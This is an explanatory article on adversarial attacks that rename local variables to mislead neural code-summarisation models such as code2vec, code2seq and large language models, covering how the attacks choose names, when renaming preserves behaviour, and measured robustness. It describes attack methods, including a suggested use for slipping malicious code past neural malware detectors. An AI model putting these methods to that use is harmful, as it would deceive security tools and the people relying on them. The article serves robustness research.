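# Renaming local variables to fool neural code-summarisation models

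## What is a code-summarisation model, and how can a variable name mislead it?

A code-summarisation model is a neural network that takes in the body of a function and produces a short description of it, which may be an English sentence or just a suitable name for the function. The body contains identifiers, which are the names programmers choose for variables, parameters, fields and other functions. The program would compute the same result if its variables were called x1, x2 and x3, but identifiers strongly affect the model's output. Renaming a single variable can often change the description without changing what the program does.

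*STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2021), a paper on attacks of this kind, gives a small example in its 2020 version. A Java method, computeProduct, has a local variable (one that exists only inside its method) called product. Given the method without its name, a model called code2seq proposes the name "product". When the variable is renamed to identify, code2seq proposes "getIdentify", even though the method still returns the same number.

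The 2021 revision includes a similar example, a method that adds up a list of integers in a variable called total. code2seq correctly proposes "sum" for this method, but it proposes "getInt" when the variable is renamed to answer. That is a reasonable name for the result of a sum, and a human reader would still see that the loop adds.

code2seq and its predecessor code2vec, both published in 2019, are old models by now. Most of the summarisers that people use in 2026 are large language models, which read a function as running text and can write a paragraph about it. But it was on the 2019 models that researchers worked out the mechanism, because the way these models handle names fits into a few lines of arithmetic.

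### Predicting a method's name

Functions in Java are called methods, and training data for naming them takes little effort to collect. Researchers take a method from a public repository, hide its name, and train the network to produce that name from the body. Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018) argued in *code2seq* that this task is a good benchmark because method names in open-source Java projects tend to be short and precise, and a method body is often a complete unit of logic.

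The right name for a method need not appear anywhere in its body. *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that copies the elements of one array in reverse order into another called newArray. The model's top suggestion was reverseArray, with a probability of 77%, although the word "reverse" does not appear in the code. So these models do pick up something from the structure of a program. Alon and colleagues suggested practical uses, such as flagging a method whose name does not fit what it does, or searching code by purpose, so that a search for serialize also finds toJson.

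Programmers build long identifiers out of short words. Splitting an identifier at its capitals and underscores gives its subtokens. For example, computeProduct splits into compute and product, and setMaxConnectionsPerServer splits into five subtokens. The method names in the code2seq experiments average about three subtokens.

### Scoring a prediction

A predicted name can be partly right, and the usual score, subtoken F1, gives credit for that. Let tp be the number of subtokens in the predicted name that also belong to the true name, fp the number of predicted subtokens that do not, and fn the number of true subtokens missing from the prediction. Then:

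- precision = tp / (tp + fp)
- recall = tp / (tp + fn)
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Capitals and word order do not affect the score. If the true name is `countLines`, then `linesCount` is an exact match. The prediction `count` has full precision but a recall of 1/2, and `countBlankLines` has full recall but a precision of 2/3.

For computeProduct, the prediction "product" has precision 1 and recall 1/2, so its F1 is 2 · 1 · 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The prediction "getIdentify" shares no subtoken with the true name, so precision and recall are both 0. The formula then gives 0/0, and F1 is set to 0 by convention. The same formula applies to a whole test set. On its largest dataset, code2seq reached a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 55.0%, which gives an F1 of 59.2%. Some papers report F1 as a percentage and others as a fraction. A lower F1 under attack means a stronger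 attack.

The F1 score ignores meaning. A model that proposes getLength for a method called size scores 0, though most programmers would accept the suggestion and code2vec places the two names close together. A fall in F1 can therefore overstate the damage when the new prediction is a synonym of the old one, which getIdentify is not.

### How code2vec represents a method

code2vec starts from the output of a parser, which turns the method into an abstract syntax tree. The leaves of the tree hold identifiers, types and literal values. The inner nodes hold grammatical constructions such as a loop, an assignment or a return statement. From any leaf one can climb to an ancestor that it shares with another leaf and then descend to that other leaf, and the route is a path. A path together with the two words at its ends makes a path-context. For the statement x = 7; the path-context is

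⟨x, (NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr), 7⟩

or, in words, from the name x up to an assignment and down to the integer 7. A method becomes an unordered collection of such triples, one for each pair of leaves, leaving out paths that are too long or too wide. During training code2vec samples up to 200 of them from each method.

A path-context can nearly describe what a method does. In a method that checks whether a collection contains a given object, code2vec gave the most weight to the path-context that runs from the field `elements` up to a for-each loop, then down through an if statement to the returned value `true`.

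The network operates on numbers, so it represents each name or subtoken as an embedding, a vector that starts with random values and that the model adjusts throughout training. code2vec keeps one table with a 128-number embedding for each identifier or other leaf value, and another table for paths. The model then makes its prediction in five steps.

1. For path-context i, code2vec looks up the vectors of the two words and of the path, and joins them end to end into one vector cᵢ of 384 numbers.
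2. It multiplies cᵢ by a learned matrix W and squashes every entry into the range from −1 to 1, which gives hᵢ = tanh(W cᵢ).
3. It computes a weight αᵢ = exp(hᵢ · a) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ · a), where a is another learned vector. The weights are positive and sum to 1.
4. It adds up the weighted vectors, v = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ. This v stands for the whole method.
5. It compares v with a learned vector for each method name in its vocabulary, and outputs the name with the largest dot product.

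Renaming a variable leaves the tree's shape and paths unchanged, but it changes the variable's vector in step 1 for every path-context that includes it. These can be a large share of the total. In a method with 20 leaves, 4 of which are occurrences of the variable, 70 of the 190 pairs of leaves (37%) include it. Renaming also affects path-contexts that don't include the variable. The weights in step 3 must sum to 1, so if the new name gives its path-contexts higher scores, all the others get less weight.

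Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) give an example of a misleading name in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. The model code2vec labelled a method that sorts an array "sort", with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the label became "contains", with a probability of 99.97%.

That name came from a search, but an ordinary replacement can also mislead a model. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models with respect to Semantic-Preserving Program Transformations*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) took a method that code2vec had correctly labelled `compareTo` and renamed its parameter `other` to `var0`. After the change, code2vec proposed `getCount`.

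code2vec has one embedding per whole name. To the model, newArray and oldArray are separate symbols, and the shared word counts for nothing. A name that never occurred in training has no embedding at all, so an attacker who wants a particular effect has to choose from the vocabulary, which is very large.

Alon and colleagues tested how much the words at the ends of the paths matter by blanking out parts of the input to the trained code2vec model. F1 was 58.4 with the full input, 40.6 with only the words, and 12.3 with only the paths. Part of the drop to 12.3 must come from the set-up, because they did not train the model on inputs with every word missing. The "words" also include types and literal values, so the test does not isolate variable names. Still, Alon and colleagues listed the dependence on variable names among the model's limitations. They had trained it on popular open-source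 projects, where naming is usually good, and they reported that its predictions tend to get worse when names are uninformative, obfuscated or adversarial.

### How code2seq represents a method

code2seq keeps the paths and changes the treatment of names. It splits each identifier into subtokens, looks up an embedding for each, and adds them:

vector(computeProduct) = E(compute) + E(product)

where E(s) is the embedding of subtoken s. This lets the model relate newArray to oldArray, and it can also make something of a name that it has never met, provided it knows the parts. The sum stops after five subtokens. GitHub's *code2seq* page, which carries the official implementation, lists the limit as a setting called MAX_NAME_PARTS. One Java method in the code2vec test data has the name imageFormatExceptionShouldProduceNotSuccessOperationResultWithMessage, and a call to it would enter code2seq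 as image, format, exception, should and produce. The other six words would have no effect.

For the path between two leaves, code2seq uses a recurrent network, a kind that processes a sequence one element at a time, and feeds it the nodes of the path in order, up to nine of them. The vector for path-context i is then

zᵢ = tanh(W [path; first name; second name])

with W again a learned matrix, and the semicolons meaning that the three vectors stand end to end. A second network, the decoder, starts from the average of all the zᵢ and writes the method's name one subtoken at a time. At each step it weights the zᵢ afresh.

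The decoder helps to explain "getIdentify". After the renaming, the subtoken identify is at one end of every path that touches the variable, and the decoder draws on those paths at each step. code2seq has no mechanism for copying a word from the body into the name, and its decoder has its own table of subtoken embeddings, so the model must learn in training to connect a subtoken in the body with the same subtoken in the name. A Java method that only returns a field called size is usually named getSize, and a model trained on thousands of such methods has probably learned to put a prominent name from the body after "get".

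Alon and colleagues also compared variants of code2seq to measure how much names help the model, using validation data from a collection of about 4 million methods.

| Variant of code2seq | Subtoken F1 |
|---|---|
| Full model | 53.2 |
| Names only, no inner nodes of the paths | 48.5 |
| Whole names, no splitting into subtokens | 40.5 |
| Inner nodes only, no names or other leaf values | 26.1 |

Removing the names lowers the score by 27 points, compared with less than 5 for removing the syntax. That gap is large for a model promoted for its use of syntax. Alon and colleagues were surprised that the variant without names still got about half the full score, because reasoning about code with no identifiers, types or constants is hard even for a person.

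An attacker can also exploit the way code2seq adds up subtoken embeddings. Because it adds them instead of averaging them, a name that repeats one subtoken five times has a vector five times as long as the subtoken's own. This vector goes into the tanh together with those of the path and of the name at the other end, and a long enough one can outweigh both. A vector's length, also called its L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has an L2 norm of 5. Springer and colleagues found that the L2 norm of a subtoken's embedding correlates with how often the subtoken occurs in the training code, so an attacker could use these frequencies to choose names without looking inside the model.

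### The datasets

Four collections of code recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Size | Origin | F1 of code2seq, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | about 700,000 methods | 11 large Java projects | 43.0 |
| Java-medium | about 4 million methods | 1,000 top-starred Java projects on GitHub | 53.2 |
| Java-large | about 16 million methods | 9,500 top-starred Java projects on GitHub | 59.2 |
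| Python150k | 150,000 files | GitHub repositories | 31.3 |

Alon and colleagues assembled Java-medium and Java-large for code2seq and took the projects in Java-small from earlier work. They reported the three Java scores, each measured on that dataset's own test portion, and Springer and colleagues reported the Python score. For their attacks, Springer and colleagues trained a separate code2seq model on each of the four datasets but tested all three Java models on the test portion of Java-small. That portion has about 57,000 methods, and about 40,000 of them have a local variable to rename.

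ETH SRI, the Zurich research group that released Python150k, describes it as 100,000 files for training and 50,000 for evaluation, stored as parsed syntax trees. A file can hold many functions or none, so the total of 150,000 files can't be compared directly with the counts of Java methods.

In the Java datasets, no project contributes to both the training and the test data. The collection of 14 million methods on which Alon and colleagues first trained code2vec is split by file instead, so one project's files can be divided between the training and the test data. Method names then leak from one set to the other, which makes the test easier. code2vec scores 58.4 on that collection and 42.7 on Java-large, so the 58.4 is not comparable with code2seq's 59.2 on Java-large.

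### Kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can add noise too faint for a person to see. In code, every changed letter is visible, so the attacker instead keeps the program's behaviour the same and tries to change as little of the text as possible. Rabin and colleagues point out that their var0 example does not fit this definition, because they were studying how models cope with ordinary edits and did not choose the name to mislead the model.

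Yefet and colleagues suggested that a malicious developer could use such an attack to get harmful code past a neural malware detector or to raise a library's ranking in a neural code search.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong prediction, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong prediction in advance. In the notation of Yefet and colleagues, a model M gives the correct output y for a program P, and the targeted attacker looks for a program P′ that behaves exactly like P but for which M gives the chosen wrong output. Springer and colleagues count a targeted attack as a success if the chosen subtoken appears anywhere in the predicted name, so "getIdentify" is a success for an attacker who wanted "identify". Yefet and colleagues require the whole label to match, so success rates from the two papers do not measure the same thing.

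A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, including its table of embeddings, while a black-box attacker does not. The distinction is less sharp in practice because a black-box attacker can train a similar model, develop an attack on it, and try that attack on the original.

There are three main ways to choose the new name. One is a gradient-based attack, which is white-box. Training a network means computing how the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, changes with each parameter, and then adjusting the parameters. The attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed, computes how the loss changes with the variable's name, and picks a name that moves the loss in the desired direction. Yefet and colleagues found ttypes this way.

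In a frequency-based attack, the attacker uses only subtoken counts from a large body of code, ideally the model's training code, and picks the new name from the common subtokens. The black-box form of STRATA works this way. Its white-box form reads the L2 norms directly from the embedding table and computes no gradients, so not all white-box attacks are gradient-based.

In a query-based attack, the attacker tries candidate names one at a time and keeps those that most degrade the model's output. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or a corpus, but must be able to query the model, and each candidate requires one more prediction.

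## When does renaming a local variable leave a program's behaviour unchanged?

A compiler uses a variable's name to work out which variable each occurrence refers to. In most programs, the spelling has no effect after that. Renaming therefore leaves the program's behaviour unchanged if every occurrence still refers to the same variable and nothing else in the program depended on the old spelling.

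### Scope, binding and capture

A declaration introduces a variable. The link between a later occurrence of the name and its declaration is a binding, and the region in which code can use the name is the declaration's scope. In Java the scope of a local variable ends with the block that declares it, so no other method can mention the variable. Programming-language theorists call a renaming that keeps every binding intact alpha-renaming. It has four conditions:

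1. The renaming changes every occurrence that refers to the declaration, and no others.
2. The new name is legal. Java and Python both reserve the word `class`, for example.
3. The new name does not collide with another variable in the same scope.
4. No occurrence ends up referring to a different variable because of the new name. This accident is known as capture.

Here is a safe case, a compilable version of the summing method from Springer and colleagues:

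```java
static int sum(int[] numbers) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int number : numbers) {
        total += number;
    }
    return total;
}
```

Renaming `total` to `answer` in all three places satisfies every condition. The version that Springer and colleagues print declares `input` as a `List<Integer>` but indexes it like an array, which a Java compiler rejects. code2seq still made a prediction because it needs only a syntax tree.

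The next class has a field, `balance`, and a method with a local variable, `sum`:

```java
class Account {
    int balance = 0;

    void deposit(int[] cheques) {
        int sum = 0;
        for (int c : cheques) sum += c;
        balance = balance + sum;
    }
}
```

Renaming `sum` to `balance` gives a method that still compiles:

```java
    void deposit(int[] cheques) {
        int balance = 0;
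        for (int c : cheques) balance += c;
        balance = balance + balance;
    }
```

After the renaming, the last line doubles a local variable instead of updating the field. That variable disappears when the method returns, so the account never receives the money.

Collisions between two locals are easier to notice in Java than in Python, because the Java compiler rejects a second declaration of the same name and Python has no such declarations. If a Python function sets `low = min(xs)` and `high = max(xs)` and returns `high - low`, renaming `high` to `low` merges the two variables, so the function returns 0 for any non-empty list of integers.

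An easy precaution is to pick a name that appears nowhere in the method. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, apply this rule to their replacement names. It fails only in unusual cases, such as when the method contains an anonymous class that inherits a field with the new name.

### Names that other code uses

A field belongs to an object, and other classes may read it, so anyone who renames `balance` has to find every `account.balance` in the program. Parameters depend on the language. Java callers pass arguments by position and never mention the parameter's name. Python callers may mention it:

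```python
def connect(host, timeout):
    ...

connect("example.org", timeout=5)
```

If `timeout` becomes `limit` in the definition alone, the call fails with a TypeError.

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, count renaming fields and parameters among their semantics-preserving transformations and test on both Java and Python. Renaming a field or a Python parameter preserves behaviour only if the rest of the program changes to match. A dataset of separate functions contains no callers to break, so the problem does not show up in the experiment.

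Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, use a stricter standard test that renames only identifiers the snippet itself binds. To test external names as well, they insert an assignment that gives the original object a new local name, as `ln = math.log` would, and use the new name in the rest of the function. This keeps the reference intact but adds a line of code, so they also test a version with a similar but useless block and no renaming.

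### Code that reads its own names

Renaming a local variable can change a program's behaviour if the program uses variable names as data. In Python, `locals()` returns a dictionary of the local variables with their names as keys, and `eval` runs a string as code, which may contain the old name.

```python
def invoice(price, tax):
    total = price + tax
    return "Due: {total}".format(**locals())
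```

Renaming `total` to `amount` in the code but not in the string makes this function raise a KeyError. A careful tool could edit the string too, but a string may also come from a file or a user, and then inspecting the function can't show which names the string will contain. Python's debugging shorthand `f"{total=}"` prints the variable's name beside its value, so renaming the variable changes the output even when no occurrence is missed.

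In Java, reflection lets a running program look up fields and methods by name. Libraries that turn objects into JSON commonly use field names as keys, so renaming a field can change the files a program writes. Reflection gives no access to the names of ordinary local variables, which is a good reason for an attack on Java code to rename only those variables.

### The Python figures in STRATA

Python makes a name local if the function assigns to it anywhere, unless the function declares it `global` or `nonlocal`. A name that the body only reads could be a parameter or come from outside the function. If the body is just `return rate * hours`, for example, `rate` could be a parameter or a constant defined at the top of the file. Springer and colleagues handled this by treating every variable in a Python function as local.

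An unknown share of their renamed functions may therefore crash or compute something else. The strongest attack lowered code2seq's F1 on Python from 0.313 to 0.153, and the version that uses only subtoken counts lowered it to 0.172. These figures show how much the model relies on names, but they come from attacks that are not guaranteed to preserve behaviour.

The effect of renaming only local variables could be smaller. Shen and colleagues found that moving external names away from the places that use them lowered the scores of all four large language models they tested, in addition to the loss from renaming locals. External names therefore seem to carry useful information, and losing it may explain part of the Python drop. The Java figures do not have this problem, since Springer and colleagues renamed only variables with a local declaration and avoided conflicting names.

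### How researchers check a renaming

Some papers rely mostly on the general principle that renaming preserves behaviour. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, a 2021 paper on attacks against comment generators, starts from the premise that a program's functionality does not depend on the identifiers its programmers chose. Yefet and colleagues consider variable renaming safe without any semantic analysis, and check only that the new name does not match an existing variable. This is nearly right for Java locals. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies and found that descriptions of identifier renaming vary in detail. They recommend that researchers report how much of the transformed code compiles and publish their validators.

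Transformations labelled "semantics-preserving" can change what a program does, so the label is worth checking. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, applied 39 such transformations from four published code repositories to C and C++ functions. They inspected up to 20 results for each transformation and found that 23 of the 39 changed the code's behaviour. The 39 include edits such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, so this is not an error rate for renaming.

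A static check examines the code without running it. Shen and colleagues confirm that the syntax tree is identical apart from the renamed words. In one experiment they also parse and compile each variant and check its bindings. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) present an attack that edits a function's structure and then renames its identifiers. They check each renaming for consistency, collisions and capture. Of their renamings, 99.58% passed, 0.19% failed and 0.23% could not be settled. Only 92.64% of their rewritten control structures passed.

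Duan and colleagues do not claim formal equivalence, because most benchmark snippets are incomplete programs that cannot run. They could run code only from Juliet, a suite of C programs with labelled vulnerabilities. They put each altered function back into its source file, compiled the original and altered versions, and compared the results. About 88% of the eligible cases gave a reliable verdict, and in 98.4% to 98.8% of those the verdict stayed the same. These figures cover the whole attack, including its structural edits, so they don't show how often renaming alone preserves behaviour.

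For a local variable, a static check is often stronger than running the code, because tests try only some inputs and compare only some effects. The tests in *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark of 164 Java programs with deliberate bugs, check return values, so they would miss a change in printed output. A correct static check of a Java local covers every input. It also works on a snippet with missing parts, since the unresolved names keep their spelling. If the method compiles and has no inner classes, an even simpler check is to compile it before and after renaming, without debugging information. The two outputs should be identical.

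The rules have to fit the language. TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave, groups a list of conditions by the column in which each `/\` starts, so a longer name before the first `/\` pushes it to the right and can change how the formula parses. For *ALIAS* (2026), a benchmark of specifications written by language models, the researchers gave every identifier a new name of the same length. They then ran a renamed specification through the TLA+ parser and model checker, a program that explores the states a specification allows.

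### Does the right answer stay the same?

A safe renaming does not change a program's output, so if a model predicts the output correctly before the renaming and gives a different answer afterwards, the new answer must be wrong. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) includes a test of output prediction on short Python functions with renamed variables. The models' accuracy fell only slightly on average, but GPT-5.2's fell from 99.24% to about 76.4%.

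In other tasks, an edit can change a program's behaviour without changing the correct answer. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) distinguishes edits that preserve the label, meaning the correct answer to the task, from edits that preserve the program's semantics. If the task is to predict a variable's type, replacing the constant 7 with 8 changes what the program computes, but the variable is still an integer.

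In name prediction, renaming a local variable can remove information needed to predict the method's name, even though the program's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a method called `averageTemperature` averages an array called `a` and keeps the running sum in a local called `temperature`. If the local is renamed to `x`, the method does exactly what it did before, but nothing in its body mentions temperature. The best available answer is now "average", which scores an F1 of 0.67 against the original name, so a model's score can drop without the model making a mistake.

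### Should a summary ignore names?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues want models to be robust to such edits. They argue that a developer exploring an unfamiliar code base should not get completely different explanations for similar pieces of code. The argument is stronger for a malware detector, because the malware's author chooses the names.

However, names give readers information that the operations do not. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, describe two channels in code, its formal behaviour and the intent that its names convey. GPT-4o recognised the game in a Python class that implements Minesweeper. After they replaced the names, it described grid updates and increments to neighbouring cells without mentioning a game. Across a benchmark of such classes, scores for GPT-4o's summaries, judged by GPT-4o itself, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On competitive-programming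 solutions, where a typical variable name is two characters long, they fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. These tests replaced names throughout the code, a much more drastic change than renaming one local variable.

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) cites a 2022 argument that adversarial examples should preserve a program's "natural semantics" as well as its operational semantics. On this view, an attack that replaces an informative name removes part of the program's meaning, even though the program runs as before. Shen and colleagues agree that neither people nor models should be expected to ignore names. Misleading cues in code give programmers false first impressions too. Shen and colleagues care about whether a reader revises that impression when the rest of the code contradicts it.

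Their experiments help to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of adding false information. Four models from 2024 had to choose which of two descriptions matched a function. With neutral placeholders such as `var0`, three of the four lost at most 0.35 percentage points of accuracy. When the names came from the function that the wrong description belonged to, the accuracy of those three fell from about 99% to between 73% and 79%. In another test, the models had to work out a variable's type from code that already determined it. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points, and no difference from the original was statistically significant.

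A sensible standard is that a model may use names to infer what the code doesn't determine, but not to contradict what it does. By that standard, if `product` is renamed to `identify` in a method called computeProduct, predicting the method name "compute" is acceptable, but predicting "getIdentify" is an error because the body still computes a product. Subtoken F1 penalises both predictions.

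## How often does an ordinary renaming change the prediction?

An attacker who renames a variable to `identify` both removes the old name and adds a carefully chosen one. To tell how much the choice of name matters, we need to know how often an arbitrary new name changes a model's prediction.

### Renaming variables to var0, var1 and so on

Rabin and colleagues measured this on a large scale. They trained code2vec, code2seq and a gated graph neural network (GGNN) on each of Java-small, Java-medium and Java-large, for nine models in all. A GGNN also starts from the syntax tree, but it adds edges for relations such as the flow of data from one variable to another. The network repeatedly updates each node's vector from its neighbours' vectors, and a decoder then outputs the method's name. No code for building the graphs was available, so Rabin and colleagues wrote their own, which included seven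 of the original ten kinds of added edge.

Each copy of a method had one variable or parameter renamed to varN, where N was a number that gave a name not already in use. A method with three variables and parameters in total therefore produced three copies. The test portions of the three datasets yielded about 1.8 million copies.

Renaming the parameter `other` to `var0` changed code2vec's prediction for a Hadoop method from compareTo to getCount. The method orders two application attempts by calling compareTo on their application IDs and, if those are equal, subtracting one attempt number from the other. The renaming left the compareTo call in place. The new name is not unusual, since it occurs in the training vocabulary and a GitHub search found it in more than 75,000 Java classes. Rabin and Alipour (2020) concluded in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving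 Transformations*, an earlier version of the study, that code2vec had relied heavily on the word `other`.

To summarise such changes, Rabin and colleagues define the prediction change percentage:

PCP = 100 × (renamed copies with a different prediction) / (all renamed copies)

A model that ignored variable names would score 0. These are the results for renaming:

| Dataset | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
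|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 54.9% | 57.2% | 28.2% |
| Java-medium | 46.6% | 48.8% | 36.0% |
| Java-large | 42.1% | 47.0% | 31.9% |
| Average, weighted by number of copies | 44.9% | 48.5% | 33.4% |

code2seq changed its prediction for almost half of the renamed copies, even though nobody had chosen the new name to mislead it, and the GGNN did so for a third. Rabin and colleagues attribute the GGNN's greater stability to the data and control dependencies in its graph, which renaming doesn't change.

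The percentages for code2vec and code2seq fall as the training set grows. More training data may well help, but each dataset also has its own test methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training size. Java-small's test set comes from one project and Java-large's from 300.

Rabin and colleagues also tried five other edits that preserve a program's behaviour. One of them, inserting an unused string declaration, left every existing name alone but changed 33.8% of code2vec's predictions, 39.2% of code2seq's and 38.5% of the GGNN's. Some of the instability under renaming is therefore a general sensitivity to small edits, which helps renaming attacks succeed.

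### Why the percentage includes wrong predictions

The prediction change percentage compares the model's new prediction with its old one, not with the method's real name. This suits Rabin and colleagues' aim of testing whether a model gives the same output for equivalent programs. The figure is easy to misread as a loss of accuracy, but most of the predictions were already wrong before the renaming.

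For code2seq on Java-large, the prediction changed for 47 of every 100 renamed copies. In 40 of those 47, one wrong name replaced another. In 5, a correct prediction became wrong, and in 2, a wrong one became correct.

Only 19 of the 100 copies came from methods that code2seq had named correctly before the edit. Renaming one variable therefore spoiled about a quarter of its correct predictions. The same calculation for all nine models, using the breakdown that Rabin and colleagues publish, gives the share of correct predictions that became wrong:

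| Dataset | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 34% | 31% | 4% |
| Java-medium | 27% | 29% | 5% |
| Java-large | 17% | 24% | 5% |

These percentages are a better baseline for an attack than the prediction change percentage. An attack that turned 25% of code2seq's correct predictions on Java-large into wrong ones would do no better than renaming a variable to `var0`. The baseline is higher for an attacker who can choose which variable to rename, because only one of the renamed copies has to make the prediction wrong.

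The GGNN changed 32% of its predictions on Java-large but lost only 5% of its correct ones, so it looks far more robust here than in the first set of figures. Wrong predictions were less stable than correct ones for all three kinds of model. This is probably because models are often wrong when they give several names similar probabilities, and a slight change in the input can then change which name ranks first.

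Methods with wrong predictions also count more heavily in the percentage because they produce more copies on average. Rabin and Alipour found that these methods had, on average, 1.4 times as many places to edit as methods with correct predictions.

The same effect distorts the F1 scores. On Java-large, code2seq scored 59.2 on the original test methods and 42.8 on the renamed copies, while the GGNN scored 55.2 and 25.2. Yet the GGNN gave the same answer as before for 68% of those copies, and nearly all of the answers that changed had already been wrong. Much of the gap must come from the mix of methods. The original test set includes methods with no variables, which are often short and easy to name, while a long method with ten variables counts ten times among the copies. A fair measurement would score the same methods, weighted the same way, before and after the renaming.

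### Longer methods and more variables

The predictions of code2vec and code2seq changed more often as methods got longer, even though a single variable takes part in a smaller share of the paths in a long method. Long methods are harder to name, and wrong predictions are unstable, which may explain the trend. The GGNN was less sensitive to length.

Renaming more variables at once changed the predictions of code2seq and code2vec more often. Rabin and colleagues renamed a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the variables in each method that had at least four. On Java-large, the share of predictions that changed rose from 43% to 54% and then 59% for code2seq, and from 46% to 53% and then 57% for code2vec. For the GGNN, it stayed between 33% and 36%.

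### Predictions that survive on a few tokens

Renaming tests whether a prediction survives one particular edit. One can also ask how much of a method a prediction needs, by deleting code until the prediction changes. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification*, did this with a tool called SIVAND. It uses delta debugging, a technique that programmers normally use to shrink an input that crashes a program. The search works on tokens, the words and symbols of the code:

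1. Split the method into two parts, and check whether the model still gives the same prediction for either part alone. If so, start again with that part.
2. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and check whether the prediction survives on the rest. If so, continue with the rest.
3. If neither works, split the method into smaller parts and repeat.
4. Stop when removing any single token would change the prediction.

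For code2vec and code2seq, each candidate also has to be syntactically valid, because both models need a syntax tree, but the code doesn't have to do anything sensible.

They ran the search on 1,000 methods that the models had named correctly, averaging 76 tokens each. On average it deleted 62% of the tokens for code2vec and 61% for code2seq without changing the predicted name. In one example, an Android method passes its argument `savedInstanceState` to `super.onCreate` and then sets up the screen. A version of the search that deletes single characters reduced it to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, and code2vec still predicted `onCreate` with a probability of 0.79. The parameter's name was gone, and since the task hides the method's own name, the only informative word left was the name of the method it calls, `onCreate`.

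This need not conflict with the finding that renaming a single variable changes nearly half of code2seq's predictions, because the experiments measure different things. The deletion search keeps only cuts that leave the prediction unchanged, whereas the renaming experiment counts every edit. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour also report their main results for correct predictions, which are more stable under renaming. Finally, deleting a name only removes evidence, while a new name can add evidence for a different answer. A model may make the same prediction without `savedInstanceState` but a different one when the parameter is renamed `count`.

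The tokens that survive reduction do not fully explain a prediction, because a method can contain several clues that are each sufficient. In one example from *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022), code2seq correctly predicted the name `main` for a method. Deleting characters left the identifier `Main` in the body, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting whole branches of the syntax tree left the method's signature. code2seq still predicted `main` from each reduced version.

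On average, 64.8% of a program could be deleted without changing a wrong prediction, compared with 62.9% for a correct one. So even when a prediction stays the same with little of the program left, the model hasn't necessarily found the right clue.

### Large language models without informative names

A large language model might depend less on variable names, since it can usually also use the function's name and what it has learned from vast amounts of other code.

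In *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2022) trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to describe functions. The functions came from CodeSearchNet, a public collection that pairs functions with their documentation. For a Java method that builds an array of database table names, the model produced "create the table names for the given table". When the variables were renamed `var_1`, `var_2` and so on, it produced "create the types of the types". Over the test data, replacing identifiers with placeholders lowered ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference, by 11% for Java and 7% for Python.

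Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on eight newer or larger models. They took 600 CodeSearchNet functions and renamed each function, its parameters and its local variables, using placeholders in one version and names from an unrelated function in another. The table gives ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Another function's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.75 | 14.97 | 12.76 |
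| Llama 3 70B | 17.82 | 15.28 | 13.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.92 | 15.94 | 14.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.81 | 14.44 | 13.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, fine-tuned | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| GraphCodeBERT, fine-tuned | 20.06 | 12.98 | 9.66 |

The four large models, which received instructions and two examples but no special training, lost 14% to 20% of their score when placeholders replaced the names. The four smaller models, which Shen and colleagues trained further on this task, lost 26% to 39%. When the names came from another function, the large models lost 23% to 32% and the small ones 45% to 52%. Large-scale general-purpose training seems to reduce the dependence on names but not remove it.

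ROUGE-L exaggerates some of these losses because it depends on exact wording. When Shen and colleagues substituted names of similar meaning, the large models' scores still fell by 13% to 25%, but some of those summaries may have been correct descriptions in different words.

The metric can also overstate a model's performance. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of each function but kept the informative names, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries scored 15.04, about the same as the 14.97 for intact code with placeholder names. This resembles the SIVAND result, but a one-sentence summary can share words with the reference without describing the function correctly.

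The study's most relevant experiment for an attack on a single local variable replaces one identifier at a time. The average ROUGE-L was 16.78 when the replaced identifier was the function's name, 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable. The function's name had the largest effect although it occurred only 1.1 times per snippet on average, compared with 2.5 times for a local variable. code2seq never receives the function's name, so its prediction depends more on the other names. This is a good reason not to assume that the code2seq percentages apply to a language model that can read the function's name.

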